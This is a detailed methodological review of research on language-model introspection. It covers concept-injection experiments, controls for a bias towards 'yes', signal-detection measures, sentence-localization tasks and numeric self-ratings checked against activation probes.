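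Sridharan found that the more firmly a model answered "no" to a question without an injection, the further the injection moved it towards "yes". Sridharan attributes this to injections weakening strong preferences for either answer and pulling the logit difference towards zero, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

If so, the net signal can mislead in either direction. Suppose an injection halves every logit difference and the model detects nothing. If the baseline is −4 on the detection question and −10 on the factual one, the shifts are +2 and +5, and the net signal is −3. If the baselines are swapped, the net signal is +3. A factual question is therefore a fair control only if its baseline is close to the detection question's. The large net signals in single models may partly reflect differences in baseline.

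Sridharan reversed the questions to separate a pull towards uncertainty from a push towards "yes". The detection question became "Was this a control trial (no injection)?", and "Is the Earth flat?" became "Is the Earth round?" The three explanations predict different shifts, assuming the model normally answers correctly when nothing is injected.

| Question asked under injection | Push towards "yes" | Pull towards uncertainty | Detection alone |
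|---|---|---|---|
| Did you detect an injected thought? | Towards "yes" | Towards "yes" | Towards "yes" |
| Is the Earth flat? | Towards "yes" | Towards "yes" | No change |
| Was this a control trial? | Towards "yes" | Towards "no" | Towards "no" |
| Is the Earth round? | Towards "yes" | Towards "no" | No change |

The two detection questions cannot distinguish detection from a pull towards uncertainty, so the factual questions are essential. In Qwen-235B, injections moved answers towards "no" both on the control-trial question, where this looks like detection, and on questions about obvious truths. Factual answers in Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B also moved strongly towards "no". Other models fitted no single explanation. In Gemma-1B, answers to both kinds of question moved towards "yes", and injections made Qwen-14B more likely to claim that the trial was a control.

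The pattern became clearer when Sridharan plotted individual questions by their baselines instead of averaging by model. Large differences, both positive and negative, shrank towards zero. Sridharan suspects that the wording of the control-trial question also confused some models, which would explain part of the remaining disorder.

In another test, Sridharan asked models about a particular concept: "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?" The injected vector stood for oceans on some trials and for something as different as possible, such as masquerades, on others. The shift towards "yes" was not significantly larger in any of the 14 models when the concepts matched. Sridharan concludes that the models do not represent what state they are in. The result is weaker evidence against detection itself, because a model that notices only that something is odd, as Lederman and Mahowald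 think models do, would also respond equally to both concepts.

### Why a large shift can leave the rate of "yes" unchanged

Lindsey designed a factual control to catch both a bias towards "yes" and a general loss of confidence. Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" to unrelated questions more often under injection, which seems to answer the objection. But Lindsey counted answers, and the logits can shift a lot without changing the count.

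If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the probability of "yes" is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

The curve is steep near L = 0 and almost flat far from it, so the effect of a given shift depends on the baseline. The table shows the effect of adding four logits to each of three invented baselines.

| Baseline L | L after injection | P(yes) before | P(yes) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | −8 | 0.0006% | 0.03% |
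| −6 | −2 | 0.25% | 12% |
| −2 | +2 | 12% | 88% |

In the first row, a researcher would need about 3,000 injection trials to expect one "yes". If factual questions start at −12 and the detection question starts at −2, the same push changes most answers to the detection question from "no" to "yes" but has no apparent effect on the factual answers.

*Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, a December 2025 blog post by vgel, reports that injecting "cat" into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B raised the average probability of "yes" on factual questions from 0.001% to 0.005%. That change is too small to detect by counting any feasible number of answers, but it is a fivefold rise in the odds, or about 1.6 logits. This figure is rough because the published percentages are rounded. On the detection question, which had a longer prompt explaining how models might introspect, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.757% to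 53.125%, or about 5.0 logits. A general push towards "yes" could therefore account for perhaps a third of the shift on the detection question, which is hard to see in the percentages.

Lindsey's control shows that injections did not push hard enough to turn Opus 4.1's firm factual denials into "yes". It does not show how far the injections moved the logit difference between "yes" and "no", or how close to zero that difference was on the detection question before injection.

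### Switching off the injection before the question

vgel is the online name of Theia Pearson-Vogel, who developed the experiment into a full paper with three colleagues. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, made use of the way a transformer handles a conversation. As it reads each token, it stores intermediate results that it consults when processing later tokens. The researchers injected a concept while the model processed an opening message and a prewritten reply, and then removed the vector before asking about it. The text was the same with and without the injection, so only the stored results could carry any information about it.

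Removing the alteration before the question, as in OWMI, keeps the vector from distorting how the model reads the question or boosting particular words in the answer. Ruling out a general push towards "yes" takes further controls, because the injection in Llama-3.1-8B was also confined to an earlier sentence and still shifted the answers to every question alike.

With a prompt that only described the experiment, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% on sham trials and 0.3% on injection trials. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document explaining how a transformer could use its earlier internal states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% on injection trials but only to 0.8% on sham trials. The added text raised the logit of "yes" by about 5.4 on injection trials and 1.4 on sham trials. If it had only made the model more inclined to say "yes", both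 logits would have risen by the same amount.

With the document in place, the injection itself pushed the model towards "yes" by 4.4 logits, and the control questions make it hard to attribute most of this to a general push towards "yes". Firm factual questions moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, but a moderate push would barely move them anyway. Six questions with no clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better test because the model's average probability of "yes" on them was about 50%. A push of 4.4 logits would raise a probability of 50% to almost 99%, but the average for these questions moved by no more than 8 percentage points.

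A pull towards uncertainty would not change the answers to those questions, but it should change the answers the model gives firmly. On the detection question, the injection moved the logit difference between "yes" and "no" from about −4.8 to −0.4, removing more than nine tenths of it. The same proportional pull on a factual question at −10 would raise the probability of "yes" to about 30%, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues observed a rise of only 0.2 percentage points.

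Uncertainty still has some influence. Answers to four questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. With some of the prompts, they shifted more than answers to the detection question did.

Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 points for the concept vectors. Ferrara objects that random directions usually disrupt a model less than concept vectors do, and that objection applies here too.

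Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. A general push towards "yes" cannot help a model choose the right number. When they read the answer from a late layer, they recovered up to 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. The model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that such a result shows only that traces of the injected concept persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

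The document did not have the same effect on every model. In Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because the false-alarm rate rose to 97%. These figures imply a hit rate of about 73%, so an injection made "yes" less likely. Without the document, the model started nearer to "no", and an injection raised the probability of "yes" by about 50 percentage points. A pull towards uncertainty would produce this reversal, although the factual controls hardly moved in this model either.

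### Control questions that resemble the detection question

A push towards "yes" might also affect only questions that sound like the detection question, in which case factual questions about penguins or the size of Australia would not reveal it. Lederman and Mahowald tested for this in Qwen3-235B, after running the usual factual controls on that model and on Llama 3.1 405B.

On most of Lederman and Mahowald's 20 factual questions, the models answered "yes" on less than 1% of injection trials. The highest rates came from questions to which a model had answered "yes" without an injection. For example, Qwen had said that household fires can destroy diamonds and that it remembered previous conversations. Under injection, it said so on only 51.5% and 54.0% of trials respectively, close to the even split that a pull towards uncertainty would produce. But Lederman and Mahowald asked each question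 only once without an injection, so it is unclear how firm those answers were.

They then kept the framing of the detection prompt, including the statement that half the trials were controls, but changed what Qwen was asked to detect. For instance, they asked whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, or whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen always answered the cow question correctly when nothing was injected. At one combination of layer and strength, it said "yes" to the cow question on 16.3% of coherent injection trials and claimed to feel hands on 29%.

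In another version, Qwen read a transcript and judged whether a different model had received an injection. At many layers it said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself, so the detection rate at those layers seems to reflect a push towards "yes" tied to the format of the question. At the layers where the two rates differed most, Qwen claimed an injection in itself on roughly 30% to 60% of trials, and none of the false claims were as frequent.

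Lederman and Mahowald originally took the gap in rates between Qwen's claims about itself and its claims about another model as evidence that Qwen accesses its own state directly. They lost confidence in this after a longer prompt about Qwen itself produced rates about as low as the prompt about another model. Much of the gap apparently came from prompt length.

Macar and colleagues tested the push differently in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. If detection came from a vector pointing in a fixed "yes" direction, reversing the vector would reverse the push. They took pairs of concepts that Gemma3-27B often detected and injected the difference between the two concepts' vectors in each direction. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs, compared with 3.2% for pairs of concepts that the model rarely detected. This rules out a simple push along one line as the whole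 explanation, but a pull towards uncertainty remains possible, since a disturbance in either direction could weaken a firm "no".

Another objection applies even when a response is specific to the detection question. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that there is no evidence the reports track changes to hidden states as such. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Singh and colleagues found that models could not reliably distinguish an injection from a matched change to the input text. A "yes" might then mean only that something about the conversation is unusual. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that changing the text also changes the hidden states, so a model may have access to those states and still mistake the cause.

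### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model that repeatedly answers "no" may still have detected something. When vgel injected "cat" with the shorter prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B denied any injected thought, but the probability of "yes" rose from 0.150% to 0.522%. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues argue that such a shift is meaningful even when the most likely answer stays the same, because some process in the model must favour "yes" when an injection is present, and other processes may outweigh it. The argument holds only for the part of the shift that exceeds the shift on suitable control questions, and the shift with the shorter prompt was small.

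The middle layers contain stronger evidence. Researchers can read them with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an earlier layer into logits as if it had come from the last one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts at layers 21 to 42 of 64. The probability of "yes" began to differ between injection and sham trials at about layer 48. With the explanatory document, it approached 100% on injection trials around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

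In the middle layers, as in the final answers, only a difference in the probability of "yes" between injection and sham trials counts as discrimination. A high probability on injection trials alone is not enough, because vgel saw a weaker form of one of the late rises when nothing had been injected.

Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their two larger models. For trials on which the model coherently denied an injection, they calculated the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" at each layer. In the middle layers this ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as on sham trials, a difference of 2.3 to 6.9 logits. The gap shrank towards the output.

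They also applied the logit lens to the factual controls, where injections left the ratio at or below its baseline in most layers. This is stronger evidence than Lindsey's control because it compares logits instead of counting answers, and because the factual questions mostly moved in the opposite direction from the detection question. So a general push towards "yes" is a poor explanation of the hidden signal in these two models. A push specific to the detection prompt's format remains possible, since the factual questions were framed differently.

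vgel and colleagues suggest that Lindsey's 20% may be a lower bound on the signal inside Claude. The open models make this plausible, but they also show that the size of the hidden signal varies with the model and the prompt.

### A strict criterion or poor discrimination

Reluctance to say "yes" resembles a strict criterion. If it works like one, weakening the reluctance should raise both hits and false alarms along the same ROC curve, without changing d′.

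Macar and colleagues weakened Gemma3-27B's learned tendency to deny having thoughts or internal states. At an injection strength of 2, the hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while the false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. They conclude that Gemma can detect more than it normally reports. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.78, which seems to show a large gain in discrimination.

Yet a change of criterion could produce the whole result. Under the equal-spread normal model, the later rates give d′ = 0.35 + 1.45 = 1.81, allowing for rounding. If d′ had been 1.81 from the start, a hit rate of 10.8% would have come with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, and 1,000 sham trials would have had about a 30% chance of producing no false alarms. The data are compatible with the possibility that the evidence stayed the same throughout while the criterion fell from about 3.0 to 1.5 standard deviations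 above the sham average. Hits rose much more than false alarms because the criterion crossed the middle of the injection distribution but only the tail of the sham distribution.

A threshold model leads to the opposite conclusion. If sham trials never cross the threshold and false alarms are guesses, the share of injections detected rises from 0.11 to 0.61. The change would then have given the model new usable evidence on half of the injection trials. Yes/no rates are not enough to tell which account is right. Comparing the ROC curves of the logit difference before and after the change would help, as long as control questions had ruled out a push towards "yes".

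The internal evidence is mixed. The features that produce Gemma's default "no" still responded to injections as before after the change, which suggests that much of the original mechanism was intact. But some of the features that carry evidence of an injection became less closely related to detection, and Macar and colleagues suspect that other sources of evidence had become available.

Macar and colleagues also trained a constant vector that improves Gemma's reports when added to its activations. On 100 concepts not used in training, detection rose by 74.7 points and the false-alarm rate stayed at zero. The vector also helped when the concept was injected at a later layer than the vector, and the same parts of the network remained important. They therefore think that the vector mainly amplifies an existing ability and makes the model more assertive. A change in the criterion for saying "yes"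 could alone explain such a large gain without false alarms only if the evidence already differed greatly between injection and sham trials.

The training that makes a model reluctant to say "yes" may also help it distinguish injection trials from sham trials. Macar and colleagues followed OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of training. After the stage in which it learned to imitate example answers, its hit rate was 11.5 points below its false-alarm rate. After the next stage, which trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones, its false-alarm rate fell to almost zero and its hit rate was 9.8 points higher than that. A stricter criterion for saying "yes" would not by itself have reversed the order of the two rates.

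## Forced-choice tasks on location, strength and cause

In a forced-choice task, every trial contains an alteration, and the researcher tells the model so. The model then has to choose the alteration's location, strength or kind from a fixed list. A bias towards or against answering "yes" matters less here because "yes" is not an option.

Suppose the model must pick which of five sentences was altered, and the researcher counts the option with the highest logit as its answer. An injection that adds three to all five logits doesn't change the answer. The injection can raise the score only if it increases the altered sentence's logit relative to the other four.

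Models may still be biased toward the first item in a list or a particular digit. Researchers control for this bias by moving the alteration between sentences. With two sentences, they run each trial twice and swap the treatments. With ten, they alter each sentence in turn and keep the text the same. A model whose answer doesn't depend on the alteration gives the same answer every time and is right exactly once per round, so it scores 1/2 or 1/10 regardless of its bias.

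Swapping stops a preference from raising the score, but the preference can still lower it. If the evidence is normally distributed, a model with a d′ of 2 and no preference is right on 92% of two-option trials. If it favours option 1 by two standard deviations of evidence, it is right on nearly all trials where option 1 is correct and half of those where option 2 is correct, for an average of 75%.

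### Finding the injected sentence

Godet introduced the task in *Introspection via localization*, a post published on 28 December 2025. The model read five short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", with a concept injected into one of them. Godet injected each of the five sentences in turn. The prompt ended with the start of a prewritten reply, which said that the model had detected a thought and began to give its location, so the model only had to supply the sentence number.

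Gemma3-27B chose the right sentence 98% of the time when the injection was at the 18th of its 62 layers, compared with 20% by chance. With 50 predictions per layer, the true rate could be as low as about 89%, and possibly lower because this was the best layer in the sweep.

Godet suggests that models do so much better here than in Lindsey's experiment because Lindsey's task also requires a willingness to report the injection. Results from Olmo3.1-32B fit this explanation well. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed activations without injecting a concept, using either dropout, which sets a random share of the activations to zero, or random noise. On more than 95% of trials, the model could tell which of two sentences they had disturbed. When they showed it one sentence and asked whether they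 had applied a perturbation, it rarely answered "yes".

Hahami and colleagues gave a ten-sentence version of the task to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in which injections had shifted answers to detection and factual questions equally. Chance accuracy was 10%. The model's accuracy reached 88% with injections at layer 2 and strength 5, and was 76% at layer 3 with the same strength and 65% at layer 4 with strength 8. For injections at layers 11 to 20, accuracy was at or below chance.

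### Comparing two strengths

In their other task, Hahami and colleagues injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, such as 3 and 7, and asked the model which sentence had the stronger injection. They then swapped the strengths. They scored the change in the logit difference between "1" and "2" from its value without an injection, which removes any constant preference for either digit. Accuracy is therefore the share of shifts in the right direction, which may differ from the share of correct answers.

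With the injection at layer 3, accuracy was 83% for strengths of 3 and 7, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy was lower for 3 and 5, as expected if the model responds to the size of the difference. But it was also lower, at 73%, for 2 and 6, which have the same difference as 3 and 7 but a larger ratio. The model's response therefore isn't simply proportional to strength. For injections at layers 15 to 30, accuracy averaged 47%.

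To explain why late injections fail, Hahami and colleagues followed an early one through the network. In a five-sentence version of the task with the injection at layer 2, the injected sentence always gained the most attention from the final token in all 32 attention heads at layer 3. An answer took longer to form, with logit lens readings of the residual stream reaching 28% accuracy at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. Meanwhile, the disturbance faded as later layers processed it. A late injection therefore leaves too few layers to turn the disturbance into an answer.

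The best results are a poor guide to typical performance. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 100% on ten-sentence localization at its best combination of layer and strength but averaged 16.8% over all combinations.

Hahami and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on localization, which raised its average from 9.6% to 60.6%. Its average on strength comparison, an untrained task, rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. They interpret this as a general skill, but 52.2% is barely above chance. The starting score is also odd, because with swapped pairs a model that ignores the injection should score 50%. Injections may often have pushed the model towards the wrong sentence, or a trial may have counted as correct only if both of its answers were right.

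### Converting accuracy into d′

By Green's theorem, two-alternative accuracy equals AUROC when the chooser has no preference between the options. The 83% for strength comparison therefore corresponds to an AUROC of 0.83, and the normal model gives d′ = √2 × z(0.83) ≈ 1.35. This d′ is the distance between the evidence for a weak injection and the evidence for a strong one, not between an injection and none.

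With m options, the altered one has to beat m − 1 others. Suppose its evidence is x. Each unaltered option falls below x with probability Φ(x), and if they vary independently, all of them do so with probability Φ(x)^(m−1). Averaging over the possible values of x gives

accuracy = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The integral has no simple solution for large m, but a computer can evaluate it for any d′ and search for the value that matches an observed accuracy.

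| d′ | Two options | Five options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 76% | 49% | 34% |
| 2 | 92% | 79% | 67% |
| 3 | 98% | 95% | 90% |

An accuracy of 88% with ten options corresponds to a d′ of about 2.86 and an AUROC of Φ(2.86/√2) ≈ 0.98. Godet's 98% with five options corresponds to a d′ of about 3.6, but the sample is small and values down to about 2.6 are plausible, so the gap between the two results is uncertain.

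As with yes/no rates, the conversion depends on the assumed model of the evidence. Suppose instead that Llama either located the injection with certainty or guessed among all ten sentences. If p is the share of injections it located with certainty, then p + (1 − p)/10 = 0.88, so p ≈ 0.87. The AUROC is (1 + p)/2 ≈ 0.93. This differs from the normal model's answer by less than the two models' answers differed for Reporter A.

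A d′ from localization can also be much higher than a d′ from yes/no answers based on the same evidence. In localization, the model compares sentences within one prompt, so anything that raises the evidence for all of them cancels out, which doesn't happen in a yes/no task. If the evidence varies with a standard deviation of 1 between sentences and 2 between prompts, a localization d′ of 2.86 would shrink to 2.86/√5 ≈ 1.28 when the model judges a single sentence, and the AUROC would fall from 0.98 to 0.82. Llama's AUROC of 0.98 measures how well it separates an injected sentence from its neighbours, and Llama could be much worse at telling an altered prompt from an unaltered one.

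### Plotting accuracy against strength

A dose–response plot of accuracy against injection strength shows whether a model responds gradually as the strength increases, which accuracy at a single strength cannot show.

Researchers need a unit of injection strength that means roughly the same thing across layers and models. One option is to divide the length of the added vector by the length of a typical activation at that layer. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, estimate that Hahami and colleagues' strength of 5 at layer 2 made the added vector about twice as long as a typical activation. *Did I See It or Think It?* reports that Gemma-3-27B detected injections at layer 37 that were one fifth as long as the activation. The two numbers come from different tasks and layers, and vectors of equal relative length can disrupt a model to different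 degrees. But a plot in these units still shows when an injection is larger than the activation it alters.

If d′ rises in proportion to strength, accuracy should follow the columns of the table above. It should start at chance when the strength is zero, climb steadily and level off near 100%. If the response were all-or-none, accuracy would stay at chance up to some strength and then jump. Very strong injections should reduce accuracy, because they disrupt the processing the model needs to answer. Godet describes this rise and fall in the five-sentence task.

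An average over concepts can rise gradually even when the result for each concept jumps abruptly. If ten concepts each jump from 10% to 100% at a different strength, their average rises in ten small steps. The plot therefore needs a separate curve for each concept, with enough trials to tell a slope from a jump.

Fornasiere and colleagues also measured comprehension at different disturbance strengths to find the useful range. They disturbed one of two sentences and asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. The range starts just before localization accuracy moves away from 50% and ends just before comprehension accuracy falls below 95%. In Qwen3-32B, it ran from 18% to 54% dropout. Because the model can still answer easy questions in this range, its localization accuracy there is hard to attribute to general impairment.

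The comprehension question also tests whether a disturbance makes the model choose the disturbed sentence whatever the question. If it did, the model would get about half the comprehension questions right. Within the useful range, all eight models answered more than 95% correctly.

Most of the eight models reached 100% accuracy in localization, so a two-option plot doesn't show which of them is better at higher strengths. A ten-option task would leave more room for differences to show, since a d′ of 3 gives 98% accuracy with two options but 90% with ten.

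The models' yes/no answers also produced a dose–response curve. When nothing was disturbed, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest disturbance, most models answered "yes" on at least 66% of dropout trials and 95.9% of noise trials. The curve was roughly S-shaped for five models.

### Adding "none" to the options

Forced-choice tasks cannot show whether a model would notice an alteration without being told about it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026) therefore describes a task with ten marked tokens and an eleventh option, "none", which is correct on sham trials. The researchers tested six sets of labels for the positions: digits, letters and words, each in normal and shuffled order. The table shows averages over the six sets.

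| Model | Right position on injection trials | "None" on sham trials |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Both columns are necessary. A model that always answers "none" scores 0% on trials with an injection and 100% on trials without one, while a model that picks a position at random scores 10% and 0%. The "none" option also makes accuracy depend on the model's response criterion again, because a model with a strict criterion for reporting a change will miss injections that it could have located. These accuracies are therefore not directly comparable with Llama's 88% in the task without "none".

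The choice of labels shifted the criterion greatly. On sham trials, Llama correctly answered "none" to 29 of 30 prompts labelled with letters in order, but to only 4 of 30 labelled with shuffled digits. The logits separate location from detection more cleanly. The position with the highest logit, ignoring "none", gives a forced-choice measure of location. The gap between that logit and the logit for "none" is a graded report of detection, which a researcher can score with AUROC against sham trials.

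Experiments on the models' attention heads suggest that detection and location are also partly separate inside the model. One group of heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it reported. When the researchers replaced the first group's values with those from a sham run, the model mostly answered "none" instead of naming a position, even when the later heads still carried the correct location.

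In the same task, the models rarely located random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors (0.8% correct in Qwen, 6.7% in Llama and 0% in Gemma). The researchers conclude that the models respond to concepts and not to disturbance in general. But they had selected the 300 concepts that models located best from a large vocabulary, and had not selected the random vectors. Rubin and colleagues found a much smaller gap in a task without a "none" option, where OLMo 3 32B located 42.8% of concept injections and 32.6% of random ones at layer 6, with chance at 11.1%. The noise that Fornasiere and colleagues used contained no concept. Some of the difference between concepts and random vectors may therefore come from how readily a model chooses a location instead of "none".

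### Telling an injection from a manipulated prompt

A model can locate a disturbance without knowing what caused it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested whether models can tell an injection from a change to the text. They compared trials with an injected concept, ordinary sham trials, and trials with instructions added to the prompt, such as "You can't stop thinking about" followed by the concept. In the third kind, only the extra text changed the activations.

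The first version of the task allowed only two answers, "thought injected" and "no thought injected". Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B reported many injections and made few false alarms on ordinary sham trials, as Claude had in Lindsey's experiment. But they also reported injections when only the prompt had changed. This result alone is hard to interpret, because neither answer properly describes a trial in which the prompt tells the model it is obsessed with sushi.

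In the three-way version, Singh and colleagues added "prompt manipulation" as an answer and told the model that each kind of trial made up a third of the trials. Llama performed near chance and mostly answered "thought injection". Gemma mostly answered "control". Qwen2.5-72B had barely reacted in the two-way test and did little better here. With a differently worded prompt, Llama split its answers on injection trials about equally between injection and prompt manipulation. The researchers had searched for the injection layers and strengths that gave the most correct answers, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the weak results.

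They conclude that success in the two-way test may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. The result more firmly supports the narrower conclusion that these models do not reliably report the cause. The manipulated instructions were visible, so a model could have identified those trials just by reading. A model that fails even on those trials may have trouble with the three-way format itself, and Gemma's preference for "control" also suggests this.

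A different score would separate these problems. A researcher could take only the injection and manipulated-prompt trials, subtract the logit for "prompt manipulation" from the logit for "thought injection", and compute the AUROC of the difference. Neither a general preference for "control" nor a constant preference for one of the two causes would affect this score. A value near 0.5 would therefore be much stronger evidence that the model cannot tell the causes apart.

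Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some text probably produces hidden states similar to those from an injection, so perhaps no model can always distinguish the two.

Models that process images can mistake injected concepts for things they see, and associations with what they see for injected thoughts. *Did I See It or Think It?* injected a concept into Gemma-3-27B while the model viewed a plain grey image, and asked separately what it saw and whether it had an injected thought. Gemma listed the injected concept as something it saw on 0% of trials at a relative strength of 0.1, 22.7% at 0.2 and 51% at 0.4. With a different prompt wording and no injection, it reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects, naming associations such as "loyalty" for a dog.

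Fornasiere and colleagues asked eight models whether a disturbance was dropout or noise, without giving them examples. For two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, accuracy rose with the strength of the disturbance. It also rose when the labels were synonyms such as "masking" and "jitter", but not with any of 50 unrelated pairs, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate". These two models seem to connect the disturbance with the meaning of the right word. Most of the others needed labelled examples to do the task.

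### Location and ordinary processing

A model that correctly locates an injection is reporting information about its internal state, even if it cannot name the cause, because the text is the same wherever the injection goes. Singh and colleagues accept that such a test gives the model access to something the text does not contain. But they object that every computation in a language model uses hidden states. A model that classifies a film review as positive also reads its own activations, and nobody calls that introspection. In their view, introspection in the strong sense requires a separate process directed at the model's own processing, and no score on a behavioural test can show that such a process exists.

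*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replies that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if it meets Lindsey's four conditions. For the fourth condition, metacognitive representation, the researchers argue that the models do not translate the disturbance directly into an answer, because a location signal alone did not make them report a position. This shows an intermediate step, but that step could still be part of how the models ordinarily process odd inputs.

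Results from untrained networks favour the more modest interpretation. Rubin and colleagues injected random vectors into one of nine sentences in networks with random weights. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify that sentence from the activations at a later token. The probe's accuracy rose from 12.2% at a relative injection strength of 1 to 16.9% at 2, 27.4% at 4 and 31.5% at 8, where chance was 11.1%. An untrained network can therefore carry a graded trace of the location. A smooth dose–response curve is evidence of such a trace, and does not require a special capacity for self-monitoring.

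A model has to learn to use the trace that an injection leaves. When OLMo 3 32B had been trained on 8.4 billion tokens, a probe could locate strong injections with 98.3% accuracy, but the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of its basic training, before any training as an assistant, its answers were 89.6% accurate.

The model may learn to find the injected sentence by a change in how it reads. When Godet asked instead which sentence the model preferred, accuracy was at chance, which argues against a simple attraction to the injected sentence. But a commenter on *Introspection via localization* reported that asking for the most abstract sentence worked at least as well as asking about an injected thought. Godet's vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may have made the injected sentence seem more abstract, and the model could have found it by comparing meanings.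 Noise and dropout carry no such meaning. For most of their models, Fornasiere and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the model picks the sentence it finds less probable.

A harder version of the task could separate the two explanations by changing the wording of one sentence and the activations of another, then asking the model to identify only the sentence whose activations were changed. A model that responds to whatever stands out would often choose the reworded sentence, while one that can distinguish the two kinds of change would not.

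## Numeric ratings of an internal state

In the tasks described so far, the experimenter set the state that the model had to report. Researchers can also ask a model about a state that arises by itself in ordinary conversation, such as by having it rate how happy it is from 0 to 9. Because nobody set that state, they need some other measure of it to check the rating against.

*Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, March 2026) used linear probes for this purpose and concluded that numeric self-reports were a viable way to track a model's emotive states. In October, Martorell and Bianchi released a larger version, *Don't Ask*, which came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Neither version assumes that models have feelings. In both, "happy" refers to a pattern in the activations that goes with happy-sounding responses.

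### Building the question

Martorell and Bianchi generated ten-turn conversations in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user and the tested model was the assistant. To take a rating after a given turn, they copied the conversation up to that point, added one question as a new user message, read the answer and discarded the copy. The original conversation never contained a rating question, so the model could not repeat an earlier rating. They could also ask many different questions at the same point in the conversation.

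The happiness question was "Hey, could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?", followed by an instruction to output only the number. Because the scale stops at 9, every possible answer is a single digit, and the first token of the reply is the whole rating.

Wording can affect the answers. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, gave models a welfare questionnaire on topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. When they rephrased the prompts without changing the meaning, the answers were generally inconsistent. Martorell and Bianchi used one wording for each state, so other wordings might give different results.

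### The written digit and the expected value

The simplest way to record a rating is to take the digit the model writes. If the model always writes its most probable digit, small changes in its leaning disappear, as they do in a yes/no answer. The alternative is to calculate the expected value over the digit probabilities:

rating = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

where p(i) is the probability that the first token is the digit i, rescaled so that the ten probabilities add up to 1. In this invented example, all other digits have a probability of zero.

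| | p(4) | p(5) | p(6) | p(7) | Most probable digit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 5 | 4.80 |
| Turn 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 5 | 5.55 |

The model writes 5 both times, but the expected value rises by 0.75. If the model instead sampled its digit from these probabilities, a researcher would need about seven samples at each turn for the difference between the averages to reach twice its standard error.

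The expected value also has limitations. It gives a model split evenly between 1 and 9 the same score as a model certain of 5, and it treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 7 to 8.

Martorell and Bianchi compared the methods on 32,000 answers. They measured how varied the answers were in bits, where ten equally common digits would give 3.32. The most probable digit gave 0.53 to 1.06 bits, depending on the state, and the expected value gave 0.85 to 1.54. The expected value also agreed better with the probes. For happiness, its rank correlation with a probe read after the question was 0.44, compared with 0.35 for the most probable digit and 0.31 for a randomly drawn one.

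### What a valid rating must show

A rating can vary without measuring anything, so it must meet four requirements to count as a report of one of the model's own states.

- Association: the rating rises and falls with an independent measure of the state.
- Causal dependence: changing the state changes the rating in the expected direction. Otherwise both might simply follow from the text of the conversation. This is Lindsey's grounding condition applied to a scale.
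- Specificity to the state: a rating of happiness follows happiness more closely than it follows, say, interest.
- Specificity to the model: a model's rating of itself differs from the rating it would give to someone else in the conversation.

A model could meet the first two requirements but fail the others. For example, if it rated the general mood of the conversation, its happiness rating would probably correlate with a happiness probe and respond to steering.

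### Testing eight models

Martorell and Bianchi tested three Llama models, four Gemma 3 models and one Qwen model, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 conversations. Sixty were about everyday topics, and they designed the other 40 to bring out particular states, with topics such as another rejected job application or a day of constant notifications. The study covered four states, which were wellbeing (happy or sad), interest, focus and impulsivity, giving 32 combinations of model and state.

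To build a probe, the researchers had the model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions twice, for instance once when told to be happy and once when told to be sad. They subtracted the average activations in one condition from those in the other and scaled the difference by the variance to get a direction in the activations. The probe score is how far a given activation lies along that direction.

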